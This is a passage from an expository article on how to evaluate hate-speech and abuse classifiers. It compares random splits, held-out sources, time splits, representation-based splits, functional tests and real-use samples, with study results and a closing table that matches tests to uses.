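Synthetic data may also help when a developer knows what the new source will be about. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled comments on six recent subjects, such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and trained three detectors on them. F1 on real posts rose for every detector on every subject, with overall gains of 7, 12 and 16 points. The existing systems had often missed hate on these subjects, so part of the gain may come from flagging more posts. All six subjects come from one benchmark, so they are weaker evidence than six separately collected datasets would be.

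### Checklists answered by a language model

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) replaces the question "is this hate speech?" with ten narrower yes-or-no questions, which may transfer better between definitions of hate speech. Examples include whether the text targets a protected group and whether its author endorses the message or only quotes it. A language model answers each question separately, and a decision tree trained on one dataset's labels turns the ten answers into a decision.

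The checklist had a higher AUC than a direct question in 37 of 40 combinations of model and test dataset. The direct question used no labelled data, while the tree had labels from other datasets, so fine-tuned models are the fairer comparison. The table averages the AUC of eight language models on the four datasets they were not trained on.

| Training dataset | Checklist | Fine-tuned | Models for which the checklist was better |
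|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0 of 8 |
| HateXplain | 0.82 | 0.82 | 5 of 8 |
| Stormfront | 0.82 | 0.83 | 3 of 8 |

Girón and colleagues conclude that the checklist is more robust, mainly because it keeps a larger share of its AUC from the training dataset. But a low AUC on the training dataset makes that share larger. With the smallest Llama model trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist's AUC was 0.64 on that dataset and 0.68 on the new datasets, while the fine-tuned version scored 0.89 and 0.85. The checklist kept more than 100% of its AUC but still performed much worse than the fine-tuned version on the new datasets.

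The tie on HateXplain depends on one model, Mistral 24B, whose fine-tuned version scored only 0.66 on new datasets. Without it, fine-tuning leads 0.85 to 0.81. Nothing suggests that the test datasets influenced tuning, since the researchers left the tree almost entirely at its default settings and used the same fine-tuning settings for nearly everything. The checklist's clearer advantage is that a moderator can see which answers led to a decision, but it needs ten model calls per text.

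### A small labelled sample from the new source

A few labelled examples from the new source can greatly improve performance on it, as they did for some groups in the bot tests by Echeverría and colleagues. However, further training on the new source alone can worsen performance on the old one, a problem known as forgetting.

Ren and colleagues measured both effects in experiments with OLID and MLMA. They further trained their OLID-trained multilingual BERT on 50, 200 or 500 MLMA tweets in one language, three times for each size. They also tried three ways of training on OLID and half of MLMA (about 6,500 tweets), and kept the other half for testing. The table gives macro-F1. The last row is calculated from the class shares.

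| Training data | OLID | MLMA English | MLMA French | MLMA Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID only | 0.795 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
| OLID, then 500 tweets in the test language | 0.435 to 0.655 | 0.510 | 0.608 | 0.684 |
| OLID and MLMA together | 0.763 | 0.512 | 0.563 | 0.650 |
| The same, with languages balanced | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.630 | 0.680 |
| OLID, then MLMA mixed with some OLID tweets | 0.754 | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.679 |
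| None: flag every tweet | about 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

In Arabic, 500 tweets worked as well as the much larger joint training set. The English gain is less impressive, because 0.510 is only 0.04 above the score for flagging everything, and some of the classifiers trained on 50 or 200 English tweets did flag everything. With small samples, starting from the OLID classifier generally worked better than starting from an untrained one, so some of the original training transferred.

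Macro-F1 on OLID fell most after training on English, although OLID is also in English. It dropped from 0.795 to an average of 0.435 across three runs, which scored 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248. The lowest score is close to that of flagging every tweet. Training on French reduced macro-F1 on OLID to 0.530, and training on Arabic reduced it to 0.655. The drop was larger when the new data had a higher share of offensive tweets, which was highest in English and lowest in Arabic. The classifiers may therefore have learned mainly to flag more often, in which case a new threshold could recover some of the loss. AUC would show how much, but Ren and colleagues report only macro-F1.

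The three joint methods lost only 3.2 to 4.1 points on OLID because they kept OLID tweets in the training data. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences between the three methods are uncertain. Ren and colleagues did not test training on a mix of 500 new tweets and old ones. That would be the obvious choice for a company with a small labelling budget and existing customers to protect. A forum that moderates only itself can ignore the loss on OLID but should still keep some of its newly labelled comments for testing, ideally from authors who are not in the training sample.

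## When a random split or another test is better

Holding out sources is the wrong test for a classifier that will never be used on a new source. A researcher might label 5,000 comments drawn at random from an archive of 200,000 and use a classifier to label the rest. The other 195,000 comments come from the same forums and authors in about the same proportions, so a random split of the 5,000 gives the right estimate of the classifier's error on them. Holding out whole forums could greatly overstate that error. In the example with three forums, it gave 25%, compared with 10% for the random split.

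Recognising authors is useful when the filter will label the rest of the same archive. When two members wrote 60% of the abuse, the filter caught 73% of abusive comments on a random split but only 40% of those by everyone else. The unlabelled part of the archive contains more comments by the same two people, so 73% is the right estimate of how much abuse the filter will catch there.

The case for a random split is weaker if the filter will run on the same forums from now on. Moderators usually ban people who post that much abuse, so the pair may be gone by next month. A random split can also train the classifier on April's comments and test it on March's, whereas a live filter handles comments written after its training data. Testing on later comments matches this use better. The company could train on comments up to September and test on those from October to December, when new members and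 slang appear about as often as they will in practice.

### Splitting by patient or by record

Medical researchers have debated the same question about patients. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue that a program meant to diagnose new patients should be tested on people absent from its training data. Their example is a program that detects Parkinson's disease from the walking speeds of four people. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. With ten records per person, a random split gives 100% accuracy, because each speed identifies one person. Testing on people left out of training gives roughly 50%.

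The difference was smaller but still large on real data. Saeb and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from the phone sensor data of 30 people. The error was about 2% on random splits, however many people they included. When they split by person, it was 27% with two people and 7% with 30. The 27% is partly due to scarce training data, since with two people the classifier could learn from only one.

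They also ran a simulation in which they could measure the true error. Each simulated measurement was

y = aβ + bu + cv + dε

where β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is a person's own constant deviation, v varies from record to record, and ε is a small further source of variation. They then tested the trained classifiers on ten new simulated people. Splitting by person came close to the true error, while the random split greatly understated it. The gap narrowed as the number of people rose from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to recognise.

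Max Little, who reviewed the paper, objected in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*. Little mainly argues that records can cluster by person and still be independent draws from one mixture of people. In that case, a random split keeps the training and test distributions the same, but a split by person does not. In one medical dataset, each person's distribution of a measurement differed significantly from that of everyone else. Little adds that a classifier will underfit if the only examples of some pattern come from the person left out.

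This argument is correct if future records come from the same people, because the target is then R_mix. A doctor with a new patient needs R_new, so the mismatch Little objects to is then part of the task. Saeb and colleagues reply that a random split of a small dataset would let a program "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

Little's other, stronger objection is that splitting by person can miss a confound. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a program can learn to detect age, and splitting by person will not expose this. The same can happen with text. Arango and colleagues added Davidson tweets to the hateful class, and holding out users could not reveal whether a classifier was recognising those tweets. Little suggests running both kinds of split and treating a large difference in results as a sign that the program may be recognising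 people.

Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, argues in the same article that a diagnostic program needs testing on new patients, but a program that follows a known patient should train on that patient's past and predict later measurements. Saeb and colleagues agree, and point out that a random split is wrong even for known patients because it uses future records to predict earlier ones.

### Too strict a test for maps

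Holding out sources can also make a classifier look much worse than it will be in use. The best demonstration comes from ecology, where researchers measure something at a few places and train a model to predict it everywhere else on the map. Spatial cross-validation keeps the test places far from the training places, often by holding out whole regions.

*Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) tested spatial cross-validation on an existing map of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, covering 928 by 1,642 kilometres. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues treated the map as the truth so they could calculate the real error of every model. In each of 500 repetitions, they drew 500 grid cells for training and estimated the error in several ways.

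Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training cells were spread across the map, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Both spatial methods were too pessimistic under every sampling pattern. The stricter one removed every training point within 350 kilometres of the test point. A circle of that radius covers up to a quarter of the map, so the test was much harder than the real task, in which most cells had a training point nearby.

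A labelled text collection usually resembles the clustered sample, with thousands of comments from a few forums and none from the others. The results of Wadoux and colleagues therefore support using a random split to estimate the error on those few forums, but not on all forums.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the simulation with two further sampling patterns. They argue that most uses lie between filling gaps and predicting for a new region. Their preferred method chooses test groups so that the test points are about as far from the training points as the places to predict are. It gave reliable estimates for every pattern except prediction for a separate region, where both it and spatial cross-validation were too optimistic. A held-out-source test can also be too optimistic if the next forum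 differs more from the training forums than they do from one another.

Many text classifiers also have a mixture of familiar and new sources. If the company expects 80% of its comments to come from its three existing forums and 20% from new ones, it can combine the two estimates:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 25% = 13%

The company needs both splits to calculate this figure. It should still report the two error rates separately, because members of a new forum will face the 25% error rate.

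### The case for random splits in language research

In language research, the best-known argument for random splits is against the standard split, one fixed division of the data that every team uses, rather than against splitting by source. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, suspected that years of work on the same test set had favoured systems that happened to suit it. They retrained six programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using *Wall Street Journal* articles. On the standard split, the programs ranked in the same order as in the published results, and every difference was statistically significant.

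Gorman and Bedrick then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits. Most of the ranking stayed the same. But the Stanford tagger, which had beaten another program, LAPOS, by 0.13 percentage points on the standard split, was significantly better on only one of the 20. On a version of the data with more consistent labels, it was never significantly better, and it scored lower than LAPOS on 14 splits.

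They conclude that researchers should use several random splits, with a correction for multiple tests, before calling one system better than another. This is good advice for articles from the same newspaper, and they do not claim that random splits predict accuracy elsewhere. One possible reason for caution is that scores were slightly higher on the random splits, probably because these divided individual articles between training and test. In the standard split, for example, "asbestos" occurred 15 times in one training article but only once in the test set.

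Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended the approach to cross-validation over several datasets. That gives a broader comparison, but it depends on the datasets being a fair sample of the texts of interest.

### Seven tasks and new samples

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits are too optimistic as well. For seven language tasks, they compared results from random, length-based and adversarial splits with results on new samples. The length-based split put the longest sentences in the test set. The adversarial split made the training and test sets as different as possible by putting a randomly chosen example and its nearest neighbours in the test set.

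The table gives the share of a simple baseline's errors that each system removed, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline. The last row instead gives an error, so lower is better.

| Task | Origin of the new sample | Random | Length | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | Another news publisher | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Telling which word a sentence contains | Another book collection | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
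| Spotting two swapped words | Another book collection | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | A later year | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emoji | A later day | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Sorting news headlines by genre | A later year | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Estimating translation quality (error) | A second test set from the same competition | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

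The random split was too optimistic for all seven tasks, the length-based split for five and the adversarial split for four. Søgaard and colleagues give the mean squared difference from the new samples as 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length-based splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits. The rounded figures in the table give 0.013 for adversarial splits, but the order is the same.

That order depends heavily on two tasks, identifying which word a sentence contains and spotting swapped words, which account for almost 90% of the random split's squared error. Without them, the three figures are about 0.005, 0.009 and 0.004, so the length-based split does worse than the random one. A difficult split therefore does not always give a more accurate forecast. Long sentences may also be no harder than short ones, as with the film reviews that Larson and Shah split by length.

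Three of the new samples came from a new publisher or book collection, and on those tasks the random-split score was too high by 0.04, 0.25 and 0.36. Three others came from the same source at a later time, and on those tasks the score was too high by only 0.03 to 0.06. With so few tasks, this is only weak evidence that a change of source matters more than the passage of time, but it is consistent with using a random or later sample when the source stays the same.

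Søgaard and colleagues also found a reversed ranking when they tested a part-of-speech program with and without a final layer that chose the labels for a whole sentence together. On random splits, the program scored 0.962 with the layer and 0.952 without it. On articles from the other publisher, it scored 0.927 with the layer and 0.930 without it, a statistically significant difference. Repeating the random split would have made researchers more confident in the version that did worse on new text.

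They recommend several independent test sets, or biased splits where new data is unavailable. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation and concluded instead that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

### Will it still work next year?

A time split tests whether a classifier will keep working on a familiar source. Søgaard and colleagues measured the effect of the training data's age by training three versions of their headline program on similar amounts of news from the same agencies and newspapers. They tested all three on articles from 2004 and scored the generated headlines based on how many word pairs they shared with the real ones.

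| Training articles | Score on 2004 articles |
|---|---|
| Random half of 1994–2003 | 0.205 |
| 1999–2003 | 0.208 |
| 1994–1998 | 0.161 |
| None: copy the first sentence | 0.110 |

The program lost almost half of its advantage over copying when it was trained on the older data. One trivial cause was that newspapers had increasingly replaced "U.S." with "US", and the program trained on older articles used the outdated spelling more often. Drift can also be much faster. In the emoji data, which covered 62 days of tweets, performance was significantly related to the number of days between training and test.

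However, the effect varies by task. Zhou and colleagues found no clear decline over a year when classifying news as reliable or unreliable. A developer should measure drift on the forum in question and leave a realistic gap between the training and test data. If labelling takes a month and the company retrains every three months, the test should cover the second to fourth months after the last training comment.

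### Splits made from a model's own representation

When a dataset has neither dates nor source identifiers, it can still be split by how a language model represents the texts. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (Züfle, Dankers and Titov, 2023) trains the model on the task, then groups texts with similar internal representations and moves whole groups to the test set. The test set contains 10% of the texts and has the same class proportions as the training set, so a difference in those proportions cannot explain a lower score.

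The researchers tried this on posts from Reddit and on HateXplain, which combines posts from Twitter and Gab. Their harder version picks test groups close to one another and far from the training texts. On Reddit, F1 for hateful posts fell from about 82% on random splits to between 0% and 25% in most cases. On HateXplain, macro-F1 fell by about 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below.

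The training data was still good enough to learn the task, since models trained on it scored about as well as usual on a separate random sample of HateXplain. Splits made with one model were also hard for the other three in the study.

These splits do not imitate a new platform. On HateXplain, the size of the drop had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much the mix of Twitter and Gab posts differed between training and test. In one case, the method had selected a group of posts on the border between the hateful and normal classes. Some of those posts may be hard for any classifier or have doubtful labels. Züfle and colleagues recommend their splits for research and say the splits probably underestimate real performance. They are useful for finding a classifier's weak points, but not for forecasting its error rate.

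### Tests of particular abilities

A functional test checks whether a classifier handles one specific kind of text. For *HATECHECK* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 people who work against online hate, and then wrote 3,728 short English examples for 29 such tests. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, including threats and misspelt slurs. The other 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

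The HateCheck paper tested two versions of BERT, one trained on the Davidson dataset and one on Founta's. On random splits, they had almost the same macro-F1, 70.8 and 70.3, but HateCheck showed that they had different weaknesses. Their accuracy on sentences that were identical except for the group mentioned was as follows:

| Group in the sentence | Trained on Davidson | Trained on Founta |
|---|---|---|
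| Women | 35% | 52% |
| Disabled people | 71% | 37% |
| Muslims | 72% | 74% |

Both versions also misclassified most replies that quoted hate to condemn it. On harmless sentences that negate a hateful statement, both were right only about 12% of the time, and Google's Perspective was right only 4% of the time. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, got 96% of these right, but it flagged so little that it caught only 9% of the hateful examples in the whole collection. The tests therefore need both hateful and harmless examples.

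Röttger and colleagues emphasise that passing a functional test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. They present HateCheck as a supplement to tests on real posts. Its overall score is an especially poor forecast of performance on real posts, because the researchers chose how many examples of each kind to write.

### A random sample of real use

The most direct test is to label a random sample of the texts the classifier will receive. HateDay, the set of 240,000 tweets from a single day, is the best available check on whether other tests predict the result of this direct test. Tonneau and colleagues drew it from a collection of about 375 million tweets, leaving out retweets. Three people labelled each tweet, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them.

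Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, compared with 40% on research datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. Base rates account for part of the difference, since 69% of the English HateCheck examples are hateful, compared with only about 0.7% of the HateDay tweets. Still, a platform could not have used the HateCheck or research-dataset figure to predict precision on its own posts.

The best type of detector also differed between the research datasets and HateDay in four of the eight languages. In Spanish, the best open-source detector outscored Perspective on the research datasets, by 54.9% to 50.9%, but scored only 11.6% on HateDay, where Perspective scored 34.1%. The open-source detectors may have had an unfair advantage on the research datasets if they had trained on some of the same texts.

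Classifiers performed better on HateDay where research datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked, with a correlation of 0.76 over the 12 samples. The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance. Differences in how common hate was may explain part of the first result, since average precision tends to rise with the base rate, and India had both the most hate and the highest score.

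Tonneau and colleagues also estimated how much moderators would have to review. If moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find only 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. To find more than 80%, they would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5 million a day for English.

HateDay covers only one platform on one day, and its sample for Kenya contains just 31 hateful tweets out of 20,000 labelled. A company can reduce the labelling work by sampling flagged comments more heavily. The estimate remains unbiased if every comment has a known, non-zero chance of selection, a condition that Wadoux and colleagues also give for their map samples.

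For example, a filter flags 10,000 of a forum's 1,000,000 comments. The company labels 500 of the flagged comments and finds 300 abusive, so precision is about 60% and the filter caught about 6,000 abusive comments. The company also labels 1,000 of the other 990,000 comments and finds 4 abusive, which suggests that the filter missed about 3,960. Estimated recall is then 6,000 / 9,960, or 60%. But because the estimate of missed comments is based on only 4 abusive ones, its 95% interval runs from about 1,100 to 10,100, and recall could be anywhere between 37% and 85%. Measuring recall for rare abuse this way therefore takes many more labels than measuring precision.

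A sample like this requires access to the new forum, so a firm that is still looking for its first customers has to rely on held-out sources until it can get that access.

### Does the random-split score already pick the best model?

A developer who only has to choose between models might not need to test on new sources. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on image tasks and found that accuracy on familiar data was strongly correlated with accuracy on new data. The pattern held for different kinds of model and amounts of training. If it always held, the model with the best random-split score would usually be the best on a new source too, even if its accuracy there was much lower.

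The correlation was weaker in some cases, including the tumour images from different hospitals in WILDS. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can even become negative. Noisy labels can cause this when the data also contain many irrelevant features, and shortcuts can make it worse. Noisy labels and irrelevant features are both plausible in abuse data, where annotators often disagree and datasets have peculiar vocabularies.

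In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues also objected that benchmarks with a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the training sources and accuracy on new ones may not test for shortcuts. If a shortcut helps on the training sources but hurts on new ones, the models that use it most should be the most accurate on the training sources and the least accurate on new ones. If the same models do best on both, the benchmark may contain no such shortcut. Its results would then be no evidence that random-split scores are safe to use where shortcuts are common.

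For text classifiers, the ranking on familiar sources only sometimes holds on unseen ones. It held in Baly and colleagues' and Zhou and colleagues' news studies. But in Fomin's study, the detector with the lowest cross-validation score came second on held-out datasets, and the part-of-speech programs changed rank on a new publisher. The news models differed by 15 to 20 points on familiar sources, while the detectors differed by at most 0.003 in AUC and the part-of-speech programs by 0.01. A random split may therefore be good enough to discard a much weaker model, but a developer needs other tests to choose between close competitors.

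### Matching the test to the use

| Situation | Main test | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the rest of an archive from a random sample | Random split | Separate scores for rare classes |
| Moderating the same forum from now on | Later comments from that forum | Separate scores for new members |
| Selling a filter to forums not yet known | Each source held out in turn | Functional tests for known weaknesses |
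| Serving existing forums and some new ones | Later comments and held-out sources, weighted by expected traffic | Separate scores for the two groups |
| Preparing for one known customer | Random sample of that customer's comments, labelled under its rules | Held-out-source test before the sample is available |
| Comparing two similar models for one source | Several random splits, compared text by text | A later sample |
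| Checking for a specific failure, such as flagging replies that condemn hate | Functional test | Real examples from the forum |
| Looking for unknown weak points | Split by the model's representation | Manual review of the errors |
| Checking a filter already in use | Random sample of current comments, with flagged ones sampled more heavily | The same check at regular intervals |
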